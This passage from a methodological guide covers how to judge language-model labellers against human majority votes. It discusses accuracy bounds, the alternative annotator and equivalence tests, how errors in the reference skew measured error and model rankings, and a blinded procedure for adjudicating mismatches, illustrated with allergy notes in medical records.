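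The proof starts from the fact that two reviewers who are both right must agree, so they agree at least as often as they are both right. Xu and colleagues assume that reviewers are positively correlated, meaning that when one reviewer is right about an item, another is at least as likely to be right about it as on an average item. Under this assumption, two reviewers are both right at least as often as the product of their accuracies. Averaging that product over all pairs gives the square of the average accuracy, so this square can't exceed the average agreement. The average includes each reviewer paired with themselves, which loosens the limit because people always agree with themselves.

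Xu and colleagues also calculate a tighter figure, √A, which leaves out the self-pairs and is 89.4% in the example. This is a true limit if the reviewers are equally accurate, but it can be too low if they aren't. Suppose two reviewers are always right and a third is right 40% of the time. Their average pairwise agreement is 60%, so the tighter figure is 77.5%, but their average accuracy is 80%.

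Reviewers' errors are plausibly positively correlated when some items are harder for everyone. Xu and colleagues tested this on computer-generated images for which they knew the right answers. Ten online workers named the most common colour in 100 images and the most common shape in another 100. A worker was right about the colour 83.6% of the time, and 85.0% of the time when another given worker was right. For shapes, the figures were 54.2% and 58.6%.

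The assumption can fail if reviewers tend to miss different things. Three reviewers might each skip a different section of the record and be wrong on a different 10% of notes. Each pair would then agree on 80% of notes, and each reviewer's accuracy of 90% would exceed the tighter maximum. The formula also gives no minimum accuracy, because three reviewers who misunderstood the task in the same way could agree on 80% of notes and be wrong about most of them.

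Xu and colleagues use the limit to check whether a model is more accurate than the average reviewer. They treat the model's agreement with the majority vote as a minimum for its true accuracy. If this minimum is above the reviewers' maximum, they conclude that the model is more accurate. The model that differed from the majority on 120 of the 1,000 allergy notes agreed with it on 88%. If the reviewers agreed pairwise on 80%, the model's 88% would be too low to support that conclusion, though it wouldn't prove that the model was less accurate than the average reviewer.

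The method favoured some models over the average reviewer on a dataset in which five people judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The reviewers' average accuracy was at most 90.4%, while SemBERT, a language model from 2020, matched the reference on 91.9% of 10,000 items. But treating that agreement as the model's minimum accuracy depends on a second assumption, that when the majority is wrong, the model is more likely to give the right label than any particular wrong one. For yes/no items, this means the model must correct the majority's mistakes more often than it repeats them. A model that learned from labels by similar people may have picked up their mistakes, and then its agreement with the vote could exceed its true accuracy. Xu and colleagues reported a confidence above 99.9% for SemBERT, but that figure accounts only for the limited number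 of test items and is valid only if both assumptions hold. They advise collecting a small set of reliable labels to check the assumptions.

### Reviewers who help to set their own standard

Many papers score both the model and each reviewer against the majority vote, then compare the scores. This favours the reviewers, because each reviewer's own vote helps to decide the majority.

If three people answer yes/no questions by tossing coins, each matches the majority 75% of the time, because a person loses the vote only when the other two both give the opposite answer. A fourth person tossing a coin matches that majority only 50% of the time. This advantage is smaller for competent reviewers, but it remains. If three reviewers independently err on 10% of the allergy notes, each matches their majority on 91.0%. A model with the same error rate, whose errors are independent of theirs, matches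 it on only 87.8%. The model therefore appears about three points worse than the reviewers, even though it is equally accurate.

Farkas and Szarvas had this problem with a real dataset in *Automatic construction of rule-based ICD-9-CM coding systems* (2008). They built software to assign billing codes to radiology reports, using data from a 44-team competition held in 2007. Their best system combined rules from the official coding guide with rules extracted from the labelled reports by machine learning. Three human coders had labelled the reports independently, and the competition used their majority as the reference.

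Farkas and Szarvas measured agreement with F1, the combination of precision and recall introduced earlier. It can also compare two people, neither of whom is the reference:

F1 = 2a / (2a + b + c)

Here *a* is the number of codes that both coders assigned, *b* the number that only the first assigned, and *c* the number that only the second assigned. If two coders each assign 100 codes and 76 of them match, F1 is 76 on a 100-point scale. For yes/no labels, F1 is identical to positive agreement. *Better to be in agreement than in bad company* notes that F1 leaves out the cases in which both coders said no. This is useful here because most of the dataset's 45 codes didn't apply to most reports.

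On the test set, the F1 scores were:

| | Against coder 1 | Against coder 2 | Against coder 3 | Against the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Coder 1** | – | 75.8 | 67.3 | 84.6 |
| **Coder 2** | 75.8 | – | 72.7 | 89.6 |
| **Coder 3** | 67.3 | 72.7 | – | 82.6 |
| **System** | 79.2 | 82.8 | 79.0 | 88.9 |

Coders 1 and 2 agreed with each other at only 75.8, but with the majority labels at 84.6 and 89.6. Farkas and Szarvas attribute the higher agreement with the majority to the coders' own influence on those labels. In the last column, which measures agreement with the majority, the system ranks second, just behind coder 2. The other columns measure agreement with individual coders, so no coder is compared with a label that includes their own vote. In those columns, the system agrees with each coder more than either of the other two coders does.

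This doesn't prove that the system was the better coder, because it had learned from training reports that carried the majority's labels, while the coders never got to study how the majority tended to code. Farkas and Szarvas suggest testing a fourth coder, who would study the majority's labels but have no vote in them. That person's score would have shown how well a human can match this reference on the same terms as the system. We can't predict whether it would have been above or below 88.9, since the fourth coder would have lost the advantage of voting but gained that of studying the majority's habits.

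### Leaving one reviewer out

An evaluator who can't hire a fourth person can treat each existing reviewer as the outsider in turn:

1. Set one reviewer's labels aside.
2. Score that reviewer against the labels of the remaining reviewers.
3. Score the model against the same remaining labels, on the same items.
4. Repeat for every reviewer and compare the scores.

When one of three reviewers is left out for comparison, the other two will sometimes disagree, leaving no majority. The evaluator can then give half a point for matching one of them. In the example with 10% independent errors, the left-out reviewer and an equally good model both score 82%, so the three-point gap disappears.

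The model still has to do more than come out slightly ahead on a small sample, and the evaluator has to combine several comparisons into one decision. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a procedure for both. It requires at least three reviewers and, in most cases, 50 to 100 items that they have all labelled:

1. Set one reviewer aside. For each item, calculate what share of the remaining reviewers gave the same label as the model, and what share gave the same label as the reviewer set aside.
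2. Give the item to whichever of the two has the higher share. If they tie, give it to both.
3. Calculate the share of items that the model received and the share that the reviewer received.
4. Use a paired t-test to check whether the model's share is significantly higher than the reviewer's share minus an allowance, ε. If it is, the model "wins" against that reviewer.
5. Repeat for each reviewer, with a correction for running several tests (the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure).
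6. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the reviewers.

Calderon and colleagues justify the allowance on the grounds that a model costs less than a human reviewer. They suggest an ε of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers. The choice can change the result. Suppose that, on 100 notes, the model does better on 8, the reviewer does better on 12, and they tie on 80. Ties count for both, so the model's share is 88% and the reviewer's is 92%. With an ε of 0.2, the model wins (p = 0.0003), although it did slightly worse than the reviewer. With an ε of 0.1, it doesn't win (p = 0.09).

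In tests of six models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, at least one model passed on nine of ten datasets under some form of prompting. But when Calderon and colleagues varied the allowance, ε, for four of the models, nearly all passed with ε above 0.3 and nearly all failed with ε below 0.05. Saying that a model passed therefore means little without the value of ε.

Rare labels are also a problem here because they produce many ties. In one of the ten datasets, people rated the factual consistency of summaries from 1 to 5, and the majority rating was 5 for 89% of summaries. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a model that always answered 5 would pass. A model that answered no to every allergy note would also pass if only 5% of the notes recorded an allergy. They propose giving more weight to items with rare labels.

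Trying many models and prompts can also make success look more general than it is. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) applied the test to models grading students' answers on 103 criteria. For 90 criteria, at least one combination of model and prompt passed. But the study tried about 56 combinations for each criterion, and only 42% of all combinations passed. An evaluator who chooses the best of 56 should test it again on new items, since some combinations may have passed by luck.

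### Equivalence tests

The alternative annotator test allows the model to be better than the reviewers. An equivalence test instead checks that replacing a reviewer with the model makes almost no difference in either direction. He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, built one on Krippendorff's alpha:

1. Calculate alpha for the human group.
2. Replace one reviewer's labels with the model's and recalculate alpha. Do this for each reviewer in turn and average the results.
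3. Repeat both calculations on several hundred random resamples of the items to see how much the two alphas vary.
4. Set a margin for a negligible difference. He and colleagues use some fraction of the difference in alpha between two separate groups of people who labelled the same items.
5. Run two one-sided tests, one to rule out that alpha fell by more than the margin and one to rule out that it rose by more than the margin. The model passes only if both succeed.

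An ordinary significance test would be unsuitable for this purpose because it can miss a difference when there are too few items. An evaluator could then make a model appear to match people by collecting very little data. In an equivalence test, too little data should make the model fail.

He and colleagues tried the procedure with GPT-4o mini on two datasets. On film ratings, the human group's alpha was 0.199 with or without the model, and the model passed. On ratings of the truthfulness of political statements, alpha was 0.098 for the human group and 0.100 with the model, but the model failed. They attribute the failure to the small margin and the higher variability.

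These results are weak evidence about the model's skill. The people barely agreed with each other. On the political statements, even replacing one person's labels with random ones lowered alpha only to 0.090, partly because one person in a group of 43 has little effect on the result. On the film ratings, the p-values also tended to fall as He and colleagues ran more resamples, although resampling adds no new data.

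A more basic problem is that an equivalence test can reject a model for being more accurate than the reviewers. Suppose half the allergy notes record an allergy and three reviewers each misclassify 10% of all the notes, independently of one another, so that alpha is 0.64. If a model that is always right replaces one reviewer, alpha rises to 0.75. With a margin of 0.05, the model would fail the test because it agrees with the remaining reviewers so much better than the replaced reviewer did that alpha rises by more than the margin.

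*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests only whether the model lowers agreement by too much. It repeatedly resamples the items, draws three human labels for each and replaces one with the model's label. The model passes only if alpha falls by less than a set margin, or doesn't fall, in at least 95% of the resamples. By default, the margin is 10% of the gap between the human alpha and 1, so a human alpha of 0.64 gives a margin of 0.036. Unlike the other two tests, this one allows different people to label different items, which is common in online labelling.

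Omar and colleagues compared 18 models with people on 20 datasets, and with their standard prompt the models passed in 71 of 201 pairings of model and dataset. One dataset, of photographs in ten categories, had separate labels that could serve as the truth. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate on it as the average person, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is better evidence for the test than the pass rates alone, though it comes from a task on which people were 94% accurate. The test stops working when people hardly agree. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2.

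### Claiming that a model matches or beats people

Researchers who claim that a model matches people should specify which people. A model can match the average online worker more easily than a specialist, and careless reviewers more easily still. Calderon and colleagues found in simulations that models needed more items to pass against accurate reviewers than against inaccurate ones. They recommend using experts where possible, and ask researchers to report the reviewers' training and agreement along with the result.

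The model and the reviewers should label the same items under the same instructions, and each reviewer should be scored against a majority vote that excludes their own. Before seeing the results, the evaluator should choose the model and the prompt, and state how much worse than the reviewers the model can score and still count as matching them.

Showing that a model beats the reviewers requires more. Calderon and colleagues do this by setting ε to zero and replacing the remaining reviewers' labels with trusted answers, such as the key to an exam. For the allergy notes, these answers could come from specialists who took no part in the vote and examined every note closely. Xu and colleagues' method doesn't need trusted answers but relies on its two assumptions. Either result would apply only to individual reviewers. A model can be more accurate than each of three reviewers and still less accurate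 than their majority, which is wrong on only 2.8% of notes in the example with 10% independent errors.

Without trusted answers, all of these tests treat the reviewers' shared judgment as the truth. Omar and colleagues note that every test relying on human labels is limited by biases that people and the model share, although inaccurate models still rarely passed in their simulation of such a bias. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for tasks with separate categories, a model gets the highest possible score in their test by always predicting the majority vote. If all three reviewers miss an allergy at the end of a long medication table, a model that finds it scores worse than each of them on that note, while a model that also misses it ties with them.

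## How errors in the vote change the model's measured error

The measured error includes reference faults, where the model is right and the vote is wrong, but leaves out shared errors, where both make the same mistake. It is therefore higher than the true error when reference faults are more common, and lower when shared errors are.

### The relation for yes/no items

Four quantities are enough to work this out, each a share of all items:

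- d is the measured error
- m is the model's true error
- r is the reference's own error, the share on which the majority label is wrong
- s is the share on which the model and the reference are both wrong

On a yes/no item, two wrong answers are always the same, so the model and the reference differ only when exactly one of them is wrong. The model alone is wrong on m − s of the items, and the reference alone on r − s. Adding these gives:

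d = m + r − 2s

Suppose the model's true error rate m and the vote's error rate r are both 5%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of items, and the measured error rate d is 5% + 5% − 0.5% = 9.5%, almost twice the model's true rate. If both are wrong on 4% of items instead, d is 5% + 5% − 8% = 2%, less than half the true rate. The two results differ only because the model and the vote make more of their mistakes on the same items in the second case.

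The measured error equals the true error when the model repeats exactly half of the vote's mistakes (s = r/2). It is too high if the model repeats fewer than half, and too low if it repeats more.

The model in the allergy example differed from the majority on 120 of 1,000 notes, or 12%. Suppose its reference comes from the three reviewers who all miss the same 4% of allergies, so that r is 5.1%. If the model's errors are independent of the vote's, s equals m × r, and solving for m gives:

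m = (d − r) / (1 − 2r)

The true error is then about 7.7%. But the model may also have missed the 40 allergies that all the reviewers missed. If it shares no other errors with the vote, its true error is 12% − 5.1% + 8% = 14.9%. Both figures are compatible with the same 120 mismatches.

### More than two categories

With three or more labels, the model and the reference can both be wrong and still differ. A note might describe a side effect, for example, while the vote is "allergy" and the model's answer is "no reaction". Let t be the share of items on which both give the same wrong label. Mismatches now also include the s − t of items on which both are wrong in different ways, so:

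d = (m − s) + (r − s) + (s − t) = m + r − s − t

For yes/no items, t equals s, so the earlier formula applies. In Pietroń and colleagues' sample of 200 sentences, s − t was 2% for o3-mini.

The difference between s and t matters most when s is large. With m and r at 5% and s at 4%, the measured error is 2% if the wrong labels always match, 4% if they match half the time, and 6% if they never match. If the errors are independent, s is only 0.25%, so the measured error stays between 9.5% and 9.75%.

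### How far the true error can be from the measured one

An evaluator who has checked a sample of the majority labels may have a fair estimate of r but usually knows nothing about s. Estimating s takes a separate check of items on which the model and the vote agree. Even without it, the formula sets limits on m. Rearranged for yes/no items, it becomes:

m = d − r + 2s

Since s can't be negative, m is at least d − r. Since s can't exceed r, m is at most d + r. And since s can't exceed m either, m is at least r − d, which matters when the measured error is below the reference's own error. Together:

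|d − r| ≤ m ≤ d + r

The same limits apply with more categories. Under these limits, the allergy model's true error is between 6.9% and 17.1%. If the three reviewers' errors had been independent, r would have been 2.8% and the range would have been 9.2% to 14.8%.

A wide range matters less when the model is still much worse than the labels. *TamilEOT* (2026) tests whether models can tell when a speaker in a Tamil phone call has finished a turn. Its labels are about 97.1% accurate, as estimated from one listener's check of 197 clips, and the best model matches them 86.1% of the time. The model's true error is therefore between about 11% and 17%, so label errors can account for only a small part of its measured error.

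If d is smaller than r, the model must have repeated some of the reference's mistakes. It differs from the reference on only d of the items, so it must have matched wrong labels on at least r − d of the items. This seems to have happened on RVL-CDIP, the standard benchmark for sorting scanned pages into 16 types such as letters and invoices. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) reports a check of all 400,000 pages, which took seven student volunteers about two years. The project lead reviewed every label that a student rejected or doubted. About 10.5% of the labels were faulty, some because the page fitted no category or more than one. On 3.84% of all pages, the label was wrong and another category was right.

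The best published model, LayoutLLM, differs from the benchmark's labels on only 1.2% of test pages. If the test pages have the same share of wrong labels as the whole collection, LayoutLLM must have repeated the wrong label on at least 2.6% of test pages, and its true error would be more than twice its measured error. This benchmark's labels came from an archive's tags, but the same arithmetic applies to labels from a vote.

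A model can be right more often than the labels used to score it, contrary to what Larson and Leach conclude, but its score won't reflect this. Even on the pages with one right category, a perfect model would lose a point for every wrong label and would rank below several published models.

### What a mismatch means as models improve

Counting every mismatch as the model's mistake is a reasonable shortcut for a weak model, but it becomes a poor one as the model improves. For yes/no items, the share of mismatches that are reference faults is (r − s) / d. With r at 5% and independent errors, the figures are:

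| Model's true error | Measured error | Reference faults as a share of mismatches |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23% | 17% |
| 10% | 14% | 32% |
| 5% | 9.5% | 50% |
| 2% | 6.8% | 72% |
| 1% | 5.9% | 84% |

On 1,000 notes, the weakest of these models has 230 mismatches with the majority vote, and 190 of them are the model's errors. The best model has about 59 mismatches, of which only nine or ten are the model's errors. Someone who read those 59 to find the best model's weaknesses would mostly be reading the reviewers' mistakes.

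The table also shows that errors in a fixed reference make a model's improvement look smaller. When true error falls fivefold, from 5% to 1%, measured error falls only from 9.5% to 5.9%. A perfect model would still have a measured error of 5%, and it could lower that figure only by reproducing the vote's mistakes, each of which would be a true error. A developer who adjusts a very accurate model to lower its measured error may therefore be making it worse.

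### Recall suffers most when the label is rare

Errors in the vote can distort precision and recall much more than they distort the overall error. Suppose 100 of 1,000 notes record an allergy, and the vote is wrong on 5% of the notes that record one and 5% of those that don't. The reference then has 95 correct yes labels and 45 false ones, or 140 in total. A perfect model answers yes on the 100 notes that record an allergy, and 95 of these answers match the reference. The model's measured precision is 95%, but its measured recall is only 95/140, or 68%. Its measured specificity is still above 99%.

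So many notes have no allergy that even a low error rate on them adds many false allergies to the reference. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* (Omurtag and Fenton, 2012) analysed the same effect in medicine and found that measured specificity falls when most patients have the condition, and measured sensitivity (recall) falls when few do.

They also derived a correction and applied it to EEG recordings from emergency patients. The reference was a reading by a specialist who had the patient's medical information, and the test was a reading without it. After allowing for inconsistency between readers, they estimated the test's specificity at 64% assuming a perfect reference, and at 81% assuming a reference with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity. The correction therefore depends on how accurately the evaluator knows the reference's sensitivity and specificity. It also assumes that the test and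 the reference err independently among patients with the same true condition.

### When the ranking of models survives

Many evaluators care less about a model's exact error than about which of two models is better. If both face the same reference on the same yes/no items, r cancels out of the difference between their measured errors:

d(A) − d(B) = [m(A) − m(B)] − 2[s(A) − s(B)]

With independent errors, s is m × r for each model, and the measured error becomes:

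d = r + m(1 − 2r)

As long as the reference is right more than half the time, a higher true error then always means a higher measured error. The gap between two models shrinks a little. When the reference's error rate r is 5%, a true gap of 2 points is measured as 1.8. Chance can still reverse a small gap in a small test set, as it can with perfect labels.

Here, the errors have to be independent across all the items, not just among notes with the same true answer. Suppose the vote misses 30 of the 100 allergies and never invents one. Model A misses 20 allergies, 6 of which the vote also missed, as chance would predict. Model B finds every allergy but invents 12. Model B has the lower true error (1.2% against 2%) but the higher measured error (4.2% against 3.8%). Model A and the vote both err only by missing allergies, so their mistakes overlap more than if they were spread at random over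 all 1,000 notes.

*Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) considers labels like these, whose errors depend only on the true answer. It proves that if the right label is still the most common one in each category, the classifier that scores best on the faulty labels also scores best on correct ones. In the example, a perfect model would have a measured error of 3%, lower than both A and B. But the theorem guarantees only that the best possible classifier ranks first, and evaluators usually have to choose between imperfect ones.

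Mistakes that a model shares with the vote for other reasons can reverse the order more dramatically. With r at 5%:

| | True error (m) | Both wrong (s) | Measured error (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model A** | 4% | 0% | 9% |
| **Model B** | 6% | 3% | 5% |

Model B makes half as many mistakes again as model A, but its measured error is little more than half as high.

Sources disagree on how large a gap between models must be before it can be trusted. *SynthAVE* (2026), a dataset of product attributes with an estimated 2.1% of wrong labels, advises treating differences of a couple of points between systems as unresolved. In *BigO(Bench)* (2025), a benchmark on the running time and memory use of computer programs, about 16% of labels are wrong, but its documentation warns against comparing that rate directly with the gap between two models. Every model is scored against the same wrong labels,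 so much of their effect cancels when models are compared. Treating the label errors as separate for each model overstated the uncertainty of the gap by a factor of 1.8 to 3.

Both positions are reasonable under the formula. If errors are independent, a label error rate r of 2.1% barely changes the gap between the two models. In the worst case, one model shares all of the reference's mistakes and the other shares none, which changes the gap by 2r, or 4.2 percentage points. If the measured gap is larger than 2r, the model with the lower measured error is better on the tested items. If it is smaller, the evaluator needs some evidence about s to tell which model is better.

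This cancelling doesn't happen if the two models were scored against different references. Menten and Lesaffre (2015) discuss this problem for medical tests in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*. They suggest using only studies that compared the two tests directly if studies don't describe their reference tests in enough detail.

Label errors have come close to reversing model rankings on real benchmarks. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in ten widely used test sets of images, text and sound. An algorithm flagged suspicious labels, and five online workers examined each flagged item that the researchers chose to check. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. Correcting them did not change the ranking of models on ImageNet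 or CIFAR-10. But on the mislabelled images, larger models matched the wrong labels more often than smaller models did, and the corrected labels less often. If the prevalence of mislabelled images in ImageNet had been 6% higher, a small model, ResNet-18, would have outperformed the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels.

### Why a model repeats the reviewers' mistakes

Assuming that errors are independent simplifies the calculation but is hard to justify for human labels. Chew and colleagues criticise the habit of treating labelling errors as random or adversarial, and describe them as a structured outcome of human judgment and effort. If the errors are structured, a model can learn them.

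A model can most directly pick up the errors in the test labels by training on labels from the same source. Nobody had published definitions of RVL-CDIP's categories, and its labelling errors run in the same direction in the training and test pages. Of the 3,878 pages that Larson and Leach moved out of the "letter" category, 84% were memos. A model trained on thousands of memos labelled as letters will learn to call such memos letters, and those answers will count as correct on test pages that are mislabelled in the same way.

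The benchmark also contains placeholder pages whose only text is a notice that an image is not available online. Most are labeled "advertisement". All 45 classifiers that Larson and Leach trained on the original labels learned this pattern and predicted "advertisement" for all 54 placeholder pages in the test set, including the 11 that had other labels.

About 35% of the test pages have a duplicate or near-duplicate among the training pages, so a model could remember the wrong label from a copy. This seems unlikely to be a second cause, because the categories with the most duplicates were not the ones with the most label errors. Letters had the highest label error rate, 31%, but only 12% of the test letters had a near-copy in training.

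A general-purpose language model may make the same mistakes as the reviewers even if it has never seen the benchmark's labels. A badly written note can mislead both, and when the instructions don't define a word, both may assume the same everyday meaning.

### Guidelines, reference, prompt and model

A low score may have little to do with the model. Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc (2024), in *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?*, separate four sources of error in labelling with language models: inconsistent guidelines, an unreliable human reference, a poorly arranged prompt and the model itself. They varied these one at a time on text-labelling cases from management research, such as sorting business proposals and customer-service messages, and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa.

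| Source of error | What they compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines | Guidelines written in one go and guidelines refined over several rounds, with GPT-4o on six tasks | Refinement raised the model's agreement with the reference by 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Reference | Three research assistants who had helped to refine the guidelines and three who only received them | The first group agreed with each other more, by 0.1 to 0.4 |
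| Prompt | Six prompts for each of four models, on business proposals | Agreement ranged from 0.49 to 0.62, with no significant effect of where in the prompt the guidelines stood |
| Model | Seven models from 2024 and 2025 | On one customer-service task, agreement ranged from 0.22 for o3-mini to 0.74 for DeepSeek-R1 |

The choice of model and the quality of the guidelines mattered much more than the prompt. But the four comparisons are separate and don't divide up the total error. The guidelines comparison also somewhat favors the refined version, because the people who produced the reference used it, so a model given the older guidelines was partly answering a different question.

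Cheng and colleagues derive an equation for agreement with an imperfect reference. For yes/no items, it is equivalent to d = m + r − 2s, but it has a separate term for the overlap, 2(s − mr). This term is zero when the errors are independent and grows as the model and the reference share more mistakes. If a new prompt or model agrees better with the same reference, it is more accurate only if the gain in agreement exceeds the rise in this term. Cheng and colleagues expect the term to change little, because a better model should also make fewer of the shared mistakes. However, they did not measure it, and the larger image models that Northcutt and colleagues tested made more of these mistakes.

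In one of Cheng and colleagues' tasks, assistants identified the intention behind each customer-service message. Those who had refined the guidelines agreed with each other at 0.61, and the others at only 0.23. Yet every model agreed more with the less consistent group's labels, by 0.16 to 0.23. Cheng and colleagues take this as a sign that the models and the less consistent group made the same mistakes. An evaluator who had only that group's labels would have overestimated all seven models.

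Another possible explanation is that the assistants who refined the guidelines, who had discussed difficult cases, may have agreed on rules that they never added to the written guidelines. The models and the other assistants had only the text. If the text supports their answers, those answers are not errors under the task's definitions, and the guidelines are at fault. Without a trusted set of answers, agreement figures can't show which explanation is correct.

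### Unreliable ratings of teaching

*All that Glitters* (Hardy, 2025) studied the rating of classroom teaching quality, a task on which even experts were very unreliable. It compared human ratings with those of GPT models and those of encoders, which are language models that turn text into numerical representations instead of writing replies. By standard measures, the encoders had state-of-the-art and even "super-human" results on every classroom task.

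Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) showed in simulations that a model can agree with reviewers more than they agree with each other, especially if the reviewers often make random mistakes. The model avoids those mistakes, but it may still have learned the ones the reviewers share.

Suppose the raters answer a yes/no question about each lesson. They are all wrong on the same 10% of lessons, and each is independently wrong on 20% of the rest. Two raters then agree on 71% of lessons. A perfect model agrees with any one rater on 72%, while a model that makes all the shared mistakes and no others agrees on 82%. Both models agree with a rater more often than two raters agree with each other, and the model with the shared mistakes scores ten points higher than the perfect one.

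Hardy therefore used methods that account for unreliable labels, and found spurious correlations and nonrandom racial biases in both the human and the model ratings. Hardy estimated that adding GPT ratings to the human ratings would make the combined ratings worse. On some tasks, however, the encoders could reduce the cost of human rating by 80% and reduce bias.

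## Deciding whether the model or the reference is at fault

The model that labelled the 1,000 allergy notes differed from the majority vote on 120 of them. Agreement statistics cannot show which side was right, so somebody has to reread the notes. People who know which answer came from the model, or who cast one of the original votes, may unintentionally favour one side.

### A procedure for rereading mismatches

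An evaluator can review the 120 notes as follows:

1. Save one final set of the model's answers and finish the written definitions.
2. Recruit at least two adjudicators who did not label the notes, and have them work separately.
3. Shuffle the mismatches and hide which answer came from the model.
4. Give the adjudicators the full text that the reviewers and the model had, and nothing else.
5. Ask each adjudicator to answer the question from the text before seeing the two competing answers.
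6. Have each adjudicator quote the passage that decided the matter.
7. Compare the verdicts, and have the adjudicators discuss the notes on which they differ.

Saving the answers matters because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Wals Zurita and colleagues ran their Spanish cancer reports through GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on ten consecutive days. GPT-4 gave identical answers in all ten runs for about three quarters of the reports, and GPT-3.5 did so for 59%. An evaluator who reran the model during the review could judge different answers from the ones that were scored.

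When a definition is unfinished, adjudicators may also apply a stricter standard than the original reviewers did. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), two people adjudicated cases where models and dataset labels disagreed on whether a text contained a hallucination (a statement its source does not support). They chose "hallucination" in 83% of the conflicts from one dataset and 73% from another, and tended to do so at any sign of inconsistency. If the original reviewers had tolerated small inconsistencies, some of these verdicts reflect a stricter standard rather than mistakes in the labels. An evaluator who finds a gap in the allergy definitions during the review should fill it and then relabel all 1,000 notes, not just the 120.

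Adjudicators from outside the panel have no earlier answer to defend. Hier, Srinivasula and Carrithers (2026), in *Note-Level Phenotyping of Multiple-Sclerosis Notes by a Large Language Model*, had a pre-medical student and a senior neurologist look for 17 kinds of symptoms in 100 notes. The two disagreed on 165 of 1,700 yes/no answers. The neurologist then settled all 165, choosing the student's label in 72 cases and their own earlier label in 93. Greater expertise could explain why the neurologist kept more labels than they changed, but so could attachment to a first answer. Hier and colleagues list this arrangement as a limitation.

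A second adjudicator lets researchers measure how much the verdicts depend on who gives them. In *Large Language Models for Distress Rating in Korean Psycho-Oncology Interviews*, one psychiatrist examined the mismatches between models and clinicians. When 150 of these mismatches were reviewed independently, the verdicts on which were ambiguous and which were definite errors agreed well with the psychiatrist's, with a kappa of 0.82.

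Hiding the source of each answer keeps adjudicators from favouring a colleague or distrusting a machine, but removing the names is not enough. The psychiatrist could not see the source labels but read the model's written reasons, which would often reveal which answer was the model's. Showing only the two answers, without reasons, is safer. Adjudicators who know that the model says yes too often may still guess which answer it gave, so the evaluator should mix the notes where the model said yes with those where it said no, in random order. This also keeps one type of mismatch from always reaching the adjudicators when they are tired.

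Adjudicators need the full text because an extract can mislead them. An extract that reads "rash with penicillin" looks decisive, but a later entry may attribute the rash to a new washing powder. Adjudicators shouldn't, however, have more information than the reviewers had. In *Skill-guided agentic reasoning enables longitudinal synthesis of myeloma records at expert-level concordance*, a senior haematologist used the same record viewer and cutoff date as the annotators to settle their disagreements. Later test results therefore could not make a reasonable answer look wrong.

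An adjudicator who answers before seeing the competing labels is less tempted to simply accept one of them. Cecil and Freedman used a similar order for chatbots' medical answers. Their adjudicators first checked each passage for factual errors, then read the comments of the people and the model that had flagged it.

An adjudicator who has to quote a passage supporting the verdict can't rely on a general impression, and a third person can check the verdict quickly. A "no" is harder to document, because no single passage can prove that a note doesn't record an allergy. In that case, the adjudicator can quote the closest passage, such as "allergies: none known", and confirm that they read the note to the end.

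### Four verdicts

Each mismatch gets one of these verdicts:

- model fault: the text supports the reference's answer
- reference fault: the text supports the model's answer
- both wrong: the text supports a third answer
- not decidable from the text: even after a full reading under the definitions, the text does not favour one answer

When there are more than two labels, unlike in the yes/no allergy question, "both wrong" is a possible verdict and can be the most common one. *Exploring the potential of Claude 2 for risk of bias assessment* compared an older Anthropic model with authors from Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical research, in rating the risk that flaws in a clinical trial had distorted its results. In 18 cases, one side chose "low risk" and the other "high risk". When the researchers reread these cases, they preferred the middle rating, "some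 concerns", in 12, the Cochrane authors' rating in six and Claude 2's in none. If they had been required to choose between the two original ratings, 12 of the 18 verdicts would have been wrong.

Adjudicators who can't choose "not decidable" have to guess, and the evaluator then counts their guesses as faults. The two radiologists in *Who labels best?* had this option. They could not see the models' output, and if a field in a scan report was still ambiguous or contradictory after they had read the whole report, they left it marked as invalid. The "not decidable" verdict is meant for notes that more reading would not settle, so length or tedium alone doesn't justify it. Some of these notes have several defensible answers, so it would be unfair to blame the model or the reference.

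### Recording the cause separately

A verdict establishes which answer was wrong, and a cause explains how somebody arrived at it. Six causes cover most mistakes in labelling text:

| Cause | Example from the allergy notes |
|---|---|
| Overlooked text | A reviewer stops reading before the nurse's entry about a rash |
| Differing criteria | A reviewer counts nausea from codeine, although the guidelines exclude it |
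| Ambiguous wording | "Penicillin allergy?" may record a fact or a question |
| Wrong inference | The model assumes an allergy because the doctor avoided penicillin |
| Unsupported invention | The model reports a latex allergy in a note that contains nothing about latex |
| Clerical slip | A reviewer understands the note but clicks the wrong box |

Most of these causes can apply to either the model or the vote, so if the adjudicators record only "overlooked text", nobody can tell later which was wrong. If they record only "reference fault", the evaluator can't tell whether to rewrite the guidelines or shorten the reviewers' shifts.

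The text can show that a reviewer's "no" was wrong, but usually not whether the reviewer missed the relevant line or read it and dismissed it. Written reasons can help separate the two. In *Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Risk-of-Bias Assessment*, two researchers compared a model's reasons with those of human reviewers. They recorded a difference in data extraction if the model and the reviewers had drawn on different facts, and a difference in judgment if they had drawn on the same facts but reached different conclusions. An evaluator who wants to make this distinction for a majority vote should ask the reviewers to mark the relevant passage when they first label a note.

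A wrong majority can also have more than one cause. If two of three reviewers wrongly voted no, one may have missed the nurse's entry while the other read it but did not count a rash as an allergy. The adjudicators should therefore record a cause for each wrong vote.

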